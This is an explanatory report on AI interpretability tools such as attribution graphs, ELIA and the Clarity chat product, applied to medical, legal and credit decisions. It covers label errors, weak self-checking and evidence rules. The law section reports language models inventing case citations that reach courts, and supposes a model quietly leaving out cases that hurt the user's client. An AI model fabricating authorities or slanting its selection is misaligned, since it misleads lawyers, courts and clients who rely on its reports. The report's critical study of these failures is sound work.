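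Pruning removes small contributions, and how much a builder prunes depends partly on how many labels she has time to check. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a language model labelled and grouped the features. Heavily pruned graphs of prompts about capitals had 40–80 features and cost about $0.05 each, while denser graphs had about 585 features and cost about $0.60. Both costs are trivial, but at a minute per label, a person would need about an hour to check a heavily pruned graph and nearly ten hours to check a dense one. Most builders will therefore prune heavily. If a stricter threshold removed the weakly contributing liver results from the preeclampsia graph, a doctor could easily conclude that the model had not used them.

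Labels can mislead more seriously. The "preeclampsia" group includes features for any text that discusses the condition or its symptoms, so their activity shows that the model was processing this patient's description partly as it processes text about preeclampsia. A doctor who sees the word on a screen, between the blood pressure and the answer, will probably take it to mean that the model diagnosed preeclampsia, which is a stronger claim. At least some of these features would presumably also be active if the notes said that a colleague had ruled preeclampsia out. Some might also respond weakly to other kinds of high blood pressure in pregnancy, which a person who chose the label after reading only the strongest examples would miss.

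Suppressing the features changed the model's question, so they affected its output. But the experiment doesn't show whether they represented a diagnosis, a suspicion or just a topic. "Text about preeclampsia or its symptoms" would be a more accurate label, though a designer with little space will be tempted to cut it back to one word.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tested automatically written concept names on people. A language model had named about 33,700 concepts, which the researchers had found by clustering short descriptions of training text. For 100 of these concepts, they showed annotators only the words most typical of the texts about each one. In 55% of 303 responses, annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts,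 people rated the language model's names a better fit than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). But every concept has a fluent name, including those whose words looked like noise, so a reader who sees only the names can't tell which concepts those are.

Merging features into groups can hide their opposite effects. Suppose one feature in a "payment history" group has an effect of +1.0 on the decision to cut a credit limit, and another has an effect of -0.8. The merged node has an effect of only +0.2 and looks unimportant, although payment history strongly influenced the decision in both directions. *ADAG* tries to prevent this by comparing both where features get their input and how they affect the output, and by penalising groups whose members have opposite effects.

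The system in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* leaves more to a language model's judgment. The model proposes groups from the 50 most influential features, sorts the rest in batches of 50, and then drops groups that seem irrelevant. Its instructions discourage groups for uninformative patterns such as punctuation and stop words, which usually include "and", "or" and "not". Leaving out such groups is probably harmless for a question about capitals, but the meaning of a contract clause can depend on whether "and" or "or" joins two conditions.

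Arrows lose information too, because an edge often appears on screen as a plain arrow, without the sign or size of its weight. In a medical textbook, an arrow from pregnancy to preeclampsia would mean that one can lead to the other, so a doctor who sees that arrow in a trace may take it as confirmation that the model understands the disease. If the builder leaves out the arrows from error nodes, a group with 60% of its input explained looks the same as a group with 95% explained.

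A written summary has to turn these arrows into sentences, using words like "recognised" and "therefore" that have no counterpart in the graph. When a language model writes the summary, someone has to check what it has added.

### ELIA: explanations written by a second model

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application for people without specialist training. ELIA traces OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives a picture of the resulting graph and a list of important feature activations, and writes an account of how the first model reached its answer. It also labels each feature based on the tokens that activate it most strongly.

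The underlying trace is coarse. Eidt and Feldhus trained a transcoder with 512 features per layer, about 16,000 in total, while Anthropic's largest had 30 million. In their published explanation for "The capital of France is", the labels include "country-related terms", "country capitals", "geographical references" and "country names". Every label would fit "The capital of Japan is" equally well. The trace shows the model handling a question about some country, but not why it answered Paris rather than Tokyo. The accompanying text doesn't mention this, and describes the last layers as "the decision-making hub".

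### What the claim checker checks

ELIA checks its explanations automatically. The explanation model first lists the factual claims in its own text. A program then compares each numerical claim with the stored data and checks that any feature mentioned is in the graph. For less concrete claims, such as "early layers handle syntax", the explanation model itself judges whether the claim is plausible given the data. Users see whether each claim passed, along with the supporting evidence.

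On the circuit pages, the checker verified 45 of 46 claims in the overviews of whole graphs, 132 of 137 about the paths around a chosen feature, and 120 of 125 about individual features. That is 297 of 308, or 96%. (The paper's text calls the circuit scores "uniformly perfect", but its own results include these 11 unverified claims.)

The published examples show how little it can take to pass:

| Claim that passed | Evidence recorded | What nobody checked |
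|---|---|---|
| The word "of" was influential, ensuring that the model gave the accurate answer "Paris" | The average influence score of "of" was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08 | Whether "of" ensured anything |
| A feature in layer 4 indicates that the model recognised the purpose of the question early | The feature's label is "Identifying country capitals" | Whether the label is right, and whether the model recognised a purpose |
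| High activation levels suggest strong confidence in the output | Late layers generally combine information into a final output | The probability that the model gave to "Paris" |

In the first two cases, the checker confirmed a detail and accepted the interpretation attached to it. It accepted the third claim because of a general principle about language models, although the builders could have had the program look up the answer's probability.

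More fundamentally, the checker compares the text with the graph but doesn't check the graph against the model. If the transcoder has introduced a step that the original model doesn't take, an accurate description of that step will pass. A wrong feature label will also pass, because the checker takes the labels as given. Eidt and Feldhus did test the graphs separately. On a set of example prompts, removing the features and paths identified in the graphs changed the output's probability substantially more than removing random ones. This is useful evidence about the graphs, but the result didn't depend on the written explanations.

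Having one model both write and judge the explanations is also circular. To limit this, Eidt and Feldhus compare data directly where they can, restrict the model with fixed rules, and use settings that make its output repeatable. The first two measures should help, but the third only means that the model will repeat any mistake it makes as a judge.

The 96% rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the checker passes false claims. Suppose 10% of the claims are false, and the checker passes every true claim and 60% of the false ones. It would then verify 90% + 6% = 96% of all claims. A strict checker given nearly perfect explanations could produce the same figure. A builder can distinguish the two cases by planting errors, such as pairing the explanation for France with the graph for a different prompt, and counting how many claims the checker rejects.

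### A study with 18 students

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 undergraduate computer science students, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. Each student spent about an hour with it and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages. One page covered circuit tracing, and the other two covered input-word scores and a comparison of the prompt with known types of task. Novices got 95% of the answers right on average, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Experience and score had a correlation of 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the AI-written explanations helped make up for non-experts' lack of knowledge.

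Failing to detect a gap is only weak evidence that the gap has closed, because the study had only 18 participants. A rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.2 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. Even if the true correlation were 0.30, a study of this size would find a significant result less than a quarter of the time.

The questions were also too easy to reveal much difference between novices and experts. There were nine, and novices scored 95%, missing less than half a question on average. Experts could not score much higher, even if they understood far more. Harder questions might have separated the groups, particularly questions that required users to notice an error in an explanation. Giving half the participants the graph without the written text would also help show how much the text contributes.

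Computer science students also can't stand in for lawyers or doctors. The students presumably already knew what a model, a layer and a probability were, yet they found the main circuit graph overwhelming and often relied on the person running the session for context, which a lawyer working alone couldn't do. They also had no client or patient whose interests depended on the answer. Eidt and Feldhus say that longer studies in professional settings are necessary.

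The ratings and interviews are more useful to a designer. Students rated the circuit page and the task-comparison page significantly higher than the page of input-word scores, which had a heatmap that confused them. They praised a view that isolates the paths connected to one chosen feature. But one of the qualities they rated was plausibility, which is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model's computation.

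### A model trained with named concepts

Guide Labs, the company behind the concept library described above, avoids some of these losses by building named concepts into the model. In June 2026 it launched Clarity, a chat product, as an invitation-only research preview. The company calls it "the first inherently interpretable AI platform" (Plant and Guo, 2026, *Introducing Clarity*). Users can see the concepts behind each part of an answer, view similar passages from the training data, and amplify or suppress a concept.

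Clarity runs on Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. To train it, Guide Labs had an annotator model tag short passages of the training text with concepts from the library, which covers subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Steerling learned to predict these tags from its own internal activity while also learning to predict text. Its concept layer sits between the last ordinary layer and the output, and splits the model's internal activity into three parts, so that

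score of a token = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model develops the unnamed concepts, about 100,000 of them, during training to represent what the library misses. People or other models have to work out afterwards what these concepts mean, as with a transcoder's features. Adebayo (2024) gives British spelling and broken text encoding as examples in *Interpretable Intelligence*, a company post he revised in March 2026. The remainder is whatever neither kind of concept captures.

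Each concept has an activity level between 0 and 1 and a learned direction that raises or lowers the score of every possible token. In an invented example, a "contract law" concept has an activity of 0.8 and raises the score of "breach" by 2.5 per unit of activity, so it adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to that score. For each token, the model adds up the contributions of at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. This sum is part of the model itself, so explaining an answer doesn't require a simplified copy that might work differently.

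The sum covers only the final step, though, so it shows which concepts contributed to a token but not what activated them. On the Dallas prompt, the layer might show that "Texas" and "state capitals" both contributed to "Austin". It would not show whether the model got "Texas" from "Dallas", because the transformer layers below activate the concepts, and those layers remain as opaque as in any other model. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

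Most of the named concepts are also topics, since they came from descriptions of what passages were about. When Plant and Guo asked about the fauna of Africa, the most common concepts included wildlife. This makes sense, as they comment, but a program without access to the model's internals could also have tagged the answer "wildlife". A lawyer who asks about a limitation period would learn little from seeing "contract law" at the top of the list.

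Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute sizes of the three parts and report that concepts account for 89.3% of the total in the instruction-tuned model, the kind Clarity uses. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, but a user who sees only named concepts needs the named share. If the named concepts contribute 2, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the combined share is 8/9, or 89%, but the named share is only 22%. If the first two numbers are swapped, the combined share is still 89%, but the named share is 67%.

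Instruction tuning also increased the overlap between named and unnamed concepts. The measure of their statistical dependence, which should be low, rose from 1.546 to 2.863. More overlap makes it harder to tell which kind of concept an answer came from.

Steerling is also a weak model by current standards. After instruction tuning, it scored 44.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects such as law and medicine, against 68.4% for the much older Llama 3 8B. Madsen and colleagues point out that comparable models were trained with far more computing power, but a lawyer using Steerling would still get less reliable answers along with the clearer explanations.

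### The company's definition of faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* means that its scores predict the effects of a specified set of interventions, within a stated tolerance. *Validity* means that those interventions put the model only into states that its training covered. Testing for this faithfulness is easier than testing whether an explanation matches everything the model computed, but the result holds only for the chosen interventions.

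At the concept layer, a contribution always matches the effect of removing it, because removing a contribution of 2.0 from a sum lowers the sum by exactly 2.0. This is an advantage of the design, but it isn't an experimental finding, since no other result was possible.

Ordinary language models rarely process text with a word missing, so blanking out a word may make them behave oddly for reasons unrelated to that word. Steerling was trained to predict text by filling in hidden tokens, so it already has a way to represent missing information. Hiding "30 weeks pregnant" should therefore be a more valid test of the phrase's importance in Steerling than in most models. Plant and Guo list tracing outputs to parts of the prompt as a coming feature, so Clarity's users couldn't run this test at launch.

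The team's early attempts to steer the model show why validity matters. They pushed its internal activity toward chosen concepts, but its main training had never included such pushes. About a third of the concepts never became active, however hard the team pushed, and the quality of the text fell. The team then trained the model on these pushes in four short phases, and both the expression of the concepts and the quality of the text improved. Even so, the exact arithmetic of the concept layer doesn't predict a push's full effect, because the push begins in an earlier layer and passes through more of the network before it reaches the output.

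An explanation can meet both conditions and still mislead its reader. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. Its scores would correctly predict the effect of changing it, but its name would be incomplete. They treat accurate naming as a separate requirement, and a buyer should too. In a bank's model, a concept named "stable employment" might partly encode age.

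### Similar passages are not necessarily sources

Clarity also shows passages from the training data that resemble a selected part of the answer. Adebayo describes the company's technology as tracing which training documents "drove" an output, but Madsen and colleagues say, under the heading "Similarity not causation", that their method makes no claim about training influence. They later call it a scalable proxy for influence that is neither faithful nor causal.

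The method averages Steerling's internal activity over the selected text. A small trained network converts the result into the coordinates of a different model, which was used to index about 11 billion passages, and a search returns the nearest ones. Madsen and colleagues say that such similarity is meaningful if it reflects the model's own representations, and that using the same encoder for both prediction and search guarantees this. Their system uses a second model and a learned conversion, so the guarantee doesn't apply. They report that when they searched for 1,000 passages taken from the index, the passage itself was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. The search therefore works well on this test, but the test doesn't show whether the passages it returns influenced the selected text.

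A passage influenced an answer if training the model without it would have changed the answer. Suppose Clarity writes that a client has four years to sue and displays a law firm's article that gives the same period. The model may have been trained on thousands of other documents that state the rule, and would probably have given the same answer without that article. But an article about another state's law might have caused an error even though it looks quite unlike the answer. If the answer is wrong, the search may even return passages that state the correct rule, because they are about the same subject, and a hurried reader could take them as support.

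A lawyer can still read the passages and check whether they agree with the answer. The heading should be "Similar passages in the training data", because "Sources" or "Where this answer came from" would imply that the passages caused the answer, and the method can't support that claim.

### One neutral answer and a hiring decision

Plant and Guo also asked Clarity to describe a computer scientist and got a description they call very male-centric. When they suppressed a concept named "Person-Role Nouns", they got a gender-neutral one. They conclude that "we can be more confident in this chatbot's ability to support the hiring process."

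This conclusion doesn't follow from one answer to one prompt, especially as the prompt didn't ask the model to assess anybody. The way suppression works further weakens the inference. According to Madsen and colleagues, suppression pushes the model's internal activity away from the concept and also directly lowers the scores of words associated with it. If those include gendered words, the text will contain fewer of them even if the model would still treat men and women differently. For example, it could write "the candidate" throughout and still rank the women lower.

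The concept's name is another reason for caution. "Person-Role Nouns" sounds like a grammatical category, and it might include words such as "manager" and "nurse", which matter in a job application. Suppressing the concept could make the model worse at comparing candidates' experience.

To support the hiring claim, the company would need to test hiring decisions. It could take several hundred real applications, make a second version of each that changes only the signs of gender, and compare the model's rankings with and without the concept suppressed. If suppression narrowed the gap between the two versions without making the rankings less accurate, the company would have more reason for confidence in its claim.

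### Keeping the limits on the screen

A screen showing every caveat would overwhelm people, as ELIA's main graph did. A common solution is to start with a simple view and let users expand it for detail. *Semantic Bundling* (2026) does this for knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts drawn from documents. Its software collapses a tangled region into one node with a label and a summary, but keeps a small picture of the region's structure and links to the original documents. Similarly, clicking on "preeclampsia" in a trace tool could show the separate features grouped under that label, their signed edges and the passages that activate them.

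Many users will never click, though, so a few limits have to be visible from the start. For the preeclampsia case, the first screen might contain the following (the numbers are invented):

| Element | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Main path | Pregnancy and high blood pressure → text about preeclampsia → visual disturbances |
| Rival path | Gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, about a third as strong |
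| Unexplained | 40% of the influence on this answer |
| Label | Chosen by a person after reading 20 passages (click to read them) |
| Tests | 6 interventions, of which 4 had the predicted effect; no rewordings tried |

Error nodes are the easiest element to leave out, because nobody can say what they mean. The tool can merge them into one grey node and draw its arrows to the same scale as the others. It shouldn't colour the node red or call it "uncertainty", since users might then mistake the node's share of the trace, say 40%, for the chance that the answer is wrong.

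The tool should also draw the rival path to scale. A doctor who sees the gallbladder features is well qualified to judge whether the model gave them enough weight. If the strongest alternative leads to the same answer, as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin does, the tool should show that too.

The passages shown as evidence for a label should include some that activate the feature only moderately or weakly. The label usually comes from the strongest examples, so they will nearly always seem to confirm it. If a weaker example is about ordinary high blood pressure in pregnancy, a doctor can see that the label "preeclampsia" is too narrow.

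The number of tests should include those that failed, and the screen should clearly show when the number is zero. A "verified" badge alone would mislead users, because they couldn't tell whether someone had tested the model or only compared the text with the graph, as ELIA's checker does.

If the builder adds a written summary, each sentence should link to the node, edge or experiment that supports it. For example, "The model asked about vision because it suspected preeclampsia" could link to the experiment in which suppressing the preeclampsia features changed the question. That experiment would justify "because", but nothing in the graph supports "suspected", so the builder should replace that word.

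## Law: traces of answers about cases and authorities

A lawyer who asks a model a legal question usually needs a conclusion she can defend to a judge. The judge will ask which statute or case supports it and won't care how she or the model came up with it. A trace is evidence about what caused the model's conclusion, but neither a good cause nor a bad one settles whether the conclusion is legally justified.

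Suppose a model advises that a non-compete clause is enforceable. The trace runs from the clause's length and territory, through features for a leading case on reasonableness, to "enforceable", and interventions support this trace. If a higher court overruled that case last month, the trace is still faithful, but the advice relies on a case that is no longer good law. In the contract scenario, a model that answers "four" for every city has a poor reason for answering "four" for Dallas, but the lawyer can still rely on the answer if the Texas statute gives the same number.

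Knowing what caused a model's answer matters more when a lawyer can't look up the right one, such as when the model estimates a claim's settlement value or chooses five cases to cite out of a hundred. If the lawyer mentioned which side she represents, the model may have left out cases that hurt her client. Checking the list wouldn't reveal this, because every case on it could be real and relevant, but asking again with the sides swapped might.

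### Fabricated authorities

A case that doesn't exist can't justify an answer, however the model came up with it. Courts now regularly see citations to such cases. Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, provides a widely used count in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. It includes *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York decision about a lawyer who had used ChatGPT. On 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill (2026). That is about three times the total of roughly 712 that Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported in late December 2025.

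Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 582 US decisions in the database that involve a lawyer, with 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. That is well under half of the US total. Most of the others presumably involve people representing themselves, who are the least likely to have a legal database or a colleague to check their work.

The database counts decisions, so it leaves out filings that nobody checked. Charlotin says it covers AI-generated arguments as well as fake citations, and includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Part of the increase may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

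### How a familiar name can lead to a false answer

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions when it lacks the information to answer them, and the mechanism they found may help explain these inventions. Initial training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, which encourages guessing. Later training teaches it to decline such questions when it acts as an assistant.

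The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin, the fictitious man from the earlier examples, plays. Some features respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant, and these directly activated a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default, increased that group's activity. Other features pushed the model towards naming a sport, but their effect was weaker, and the model apologised. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", because features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features.

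This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, none of these features were active, and the model said it couldn't confidently name one.

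The researchers then changed the "known answer" features in all four questions:

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activated | The model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppressed | It sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| A paper by Batson | Activated | It invented an answer, and stronger activation had a stronger effect |
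| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly suppressed | The "can't answer" features became more active, and it eventually declined |

Activating unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer, which doesn't fit the explanation that these features help to cause refusals. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, as in many of their other experiments.

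Other models have similar features. Changing them can make a chat model refuse questions about well-known entities, or invent attributes for unknown ones. The features seem to work partly by disrupting the attention heads that carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt.

### From a misattributed paper to an invented case

A false case citation could arise in a similar way. Suppose a lawyer asks for a Second Circuit decision on an airline's liability for a passenger's knee injury. Because the court and the subject are both familiar, the "known answer" features might suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model has no information about such a decision. The model would then write the sort of case name that usually follows such a request.

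The Karpathy example doesn't show that this happens. The model named a real paper and gave it the wrong author, but to fabricate a case citation it has to invent the parties, volume, page and year over many tokens. The traced mechanism concerns whether the model answers or apologises, and doesn't explain where the invented details come from. The addition feature that gave the right year for the *Polymer* citation suggests how an invented case might get a volume number that matches its year, but nobody in that study traced a legal citation.

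The default refusal may also have less influence on drafting than on answering questions, because a half-written brief that ends with "As the court held in" is more like the bare sentence about Batkin, which the model completed with "Pickleball", than like a question. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the internal representation of whether a question has an answer also appears to be separate from the tendency to decline, so a model like that could represent a request as unanswerable and still produce a citation.

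A proper test would use requests that lead a model to cite real cases and similar requests that lead it to invent them. The experimenter would trace the first token of each case name and suppress the "known answer" features. If the model then withheld the invented cases but still gave the real ones, the features would be useful for detecting fabrication. If it withheld both equally often, the features would probably reflect only how familiar the subject is, and they couldn't be used to tell real cases from invented ones.

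Looking up the case would still be the better check even if the test succeeded. It takes about a minute, works for any model and shows directly whether the case exists. The lawyer can then read the opinion to see whether it supports her point, and check whether a later court overruled it. Courts increasingly expect such checks, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court-rule change that requires verification that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". A graph with strong "known answer" features would not meet that requirement.

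Software can do some of the checking. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, considers how courts could use such tools. Matching citations against a database should catch most invented cases, but a real case with a false description would pass, so somebody still has to read the case. A trace might help to rank citations by risk in a very long document, but this would save a lawyer little time because she has to check all of them anyway.

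### Research tools that answer from retrieved documents

Many legal research tools search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, should reduce invented citations because the model has real ones to copy, but it doesn't eliminate errors. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that gives hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools. The products have changed since the research was done, so these rates may be out of date.

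A lawyer using these tools needs to know whether the answer follows from the retrieved passages, and a trace could in principle help. In the most relevant experiment, Guo, Lin and colleagues (*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, May 2026) computed attribution graphs for correct and incorrect answers and looked for differences in the graphs' shape.

The researchers used Llama 3 8B Instruct and three sets of general-knowledge questions, none of them legal, that require combining facts from several passages (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded the answers, and the researchers kept 500 correct and 500 incorrect ones from each set. They added up the feature-level contributions for each pair of tokens, so their graphs link words in the question, the passages and the answer. The graphs show which words influenced which, but they contain no labelled concepts.

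Graphs of correct answers had longer paths, more connections and more activity in the model's middle layers (roughly layers 8 to 18) than graphs of incorrect answers. Their influence was also spread over more tokens, while a few tokens dominated the graphs of incorrect answers. The differences were similar in Qwen3 8B.

They then trained a detector, a small neural network that takes a graph and predicts whether the answer is correct. For each dataset, they used half of the 1,000 graphs for training and validation and the other half for testing. Half the answers in the test set were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. As a baseline, they asked Llama whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Guo and colleagues report that the detector improved accuracy over this baseline by 11.53% on average. This is probably a relative gain, since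 elsewhere in the paper they describe a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement. If the baseline were right 60% of the time, the detector would be right about 67% of the time.

Accuracy on a balanced test can also sound better than it would feel in practice. Take a detector that is right about 70% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and a legal tool that gives 200 wrong answers in 1,000 (all invented numbers):

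| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 140 | 60 |
| Right answers | 240 | 560 |

Only 140 of the 380 flagged answers (37%) are wrong. Nearly 10% of the 620 that pass are also wrong, so the lawyer would still have to check both groups.

A more basic problem is that Guo and colleagues treat incorrect answers as unfaithful and correct ones as faithful. A model might produce the right rule from its training and cite a retrieved case that doesn't support it. They would mark that answer correct, but a court would treat the citation as misleading.

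The detector may also be measuring whether the model stopped early, rather than whether its answer was faithful. One question in the paper asks which character a singer plays in the film *Country Strong*. The model worked out that the singer was Tim McGraw and gave his name instead of the character's. An answer that stops a step early will probably have shorter paths for that reason alone. Many legal errors don't involve stopping early. A model could go through every element of a claim, miss an exception in the last clause of the statute, and still produce a long, well-connected graph.

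The researchers' other experiment is closer to a problem lawyers face. They gave the model a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages for 667 questions. In wrong answers, the question's words had less influence on one another in the early layers, and more direct influence on the parts of the answer that matched the passages. The researchers interpret this as the model matching the passages superficially without a firm grasp of the question. In law, the equivalent mistake would be relying on a case with similar facts that decided a different issue.

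To correct this, they changed the model's attention while it answered. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's words by 1.5 and halved attention to the passages. In later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the answer by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers. This is some evidence that the pattern contributes to the errors. But they seem to have found the pattern and tested the fix on the same questions, and they compared the result only with the unmodified model. A random reweighting of the same size would have been a useful control.

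Applying this work to law would require legal passages, and lawyers to mark the answers and the support for them. The Texas law feature in the capitals graph shows that a model can represent legal topics, but it does not show how the model applies a rule to a client's facts.

### A trace as evidence in court

The parties to a lawsuit may dispute why a model gave a particular answer. A rejected job applicant might claim that an employer's model counted his age against him, and the employer might respond with a trace that contains no age feature. A party might also use a trace to persuade a court that an AI-generated analysis is reliable.

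In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, it will help the judge or jury, it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the expert applied those methods reliably. Presenting an attribution graph to a jury would almost always require an expert, so courts would probably apply Rule 702 in most disputes about traces.

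The rule is less clear about AI output that a party offers without an expert, for example through an employee who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability standards to such output. The federal judiciary published it for comment in August 2025, but it isn't in force. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee, which he chairs, revised the draft in May 2026 and declined to recommend action on it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

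Progress since then has been slow. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a committee meeting on 15 October at which invited experts struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

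The revised draft still helps show how a court might view a trace. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In the accompanying note, the committee says that if nobody can explain a system's results, courts should in most cases find its reliability unproven. A party could overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and by showing a low error rate, for example through validation studies.

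A trace of one answer doesn't give an error rate, so it wouldn't by itself establish the reliability that the draft would require in every case, even if it seems to supply the missing explanation. A party with only a good validation study would therefore be in a stronger position than one with only a trace, however good the trace.

The trace itself would also be open to question. The left column of the table below summarises points from the committee's note, and the other columns apply them to an attribution graph.

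| Point for the court | What the party could offer | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Validation in similar circumstances | Interventions on the disputed prompt and on rewordings | The method's published tests used short prompts on other subjects |
| Records that allow an audit | The saved prompt, model version, transcoder and settings | A transcoder trained from another seed may give different features |
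| Access for the opponent and independent evaluators | An open model that anyone can trace | The disputed decision came from a commercial model with private internals |
| Information about how and why the process works | The full graph, including error nodes | Labels and groups depend on the analyst's judgment |

The employer's trace would be weak evidence, because a missing age feature does little to show that the model ignored age, just as a missing postcode feature does little to show that a bank's model ignored postcode. Changing only the age in a few hundred applications and comparing the model's answers would give the court better evidence, and a jury could understand that test without an explanation of transcoders.

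Some critics of Rule 707 fear that a need for technical experts would favour wealthy litigants, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Experts who can defend an attribution graph under cross-examination are presumably scarcer than most, and the applicant would need one to challenge the employer's expert.

Opponents can often learn more from the prompts than from a trace. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas case in which an expert for the manufacturer 3M had to explain about 350 pages of ChatGPT history at his deposition. One of his requests was to "show how 3M is 0% at fault," which revealed his aim without a feature graph. In a federal case in Connecticut, a magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over its expert's prompts as part of her methodology, though the order is on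 hold until the district judge reviews it. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports an Ontario proposal, awaiting the Attorney General's approval in November, that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts.

An expert who plans to testify about a trace should therefore keep a record of every prompt, graph and failed intervention, because the other side may well ask for the ones she didn't show the court.

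## Finance: credit decisions and the duty to give reasons

The law often entitles people to an explanation when a bank turns them down for a loan, even though most of them never go to court. The explanation must be accurate, and a person with no technical training must be able to use it.

### What a lender has to explain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending and gives refused applicants a right to reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons. The lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed its internal standards or that her score was too low. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her, and the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. If the age of the car she wanted to buy was a principal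 reason, the lender must name it, even if she can't see why it matters. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's status before citing it. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation and doesn't depend on the circulars.

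The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22 in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data-protection authority,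 which weighs the interests on both sides.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including creditworthiness assessments, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it depends on a system's classification as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

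### What bank model reviewers can rely on

Large banks usually have a team, separate from the developers, that reviews models before and during use. From 2011, US reviewers worked from guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

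The new guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring, governance and vendor products. Validation includes checking whether a model's design is conceptually sound and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and the OCC says that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism.

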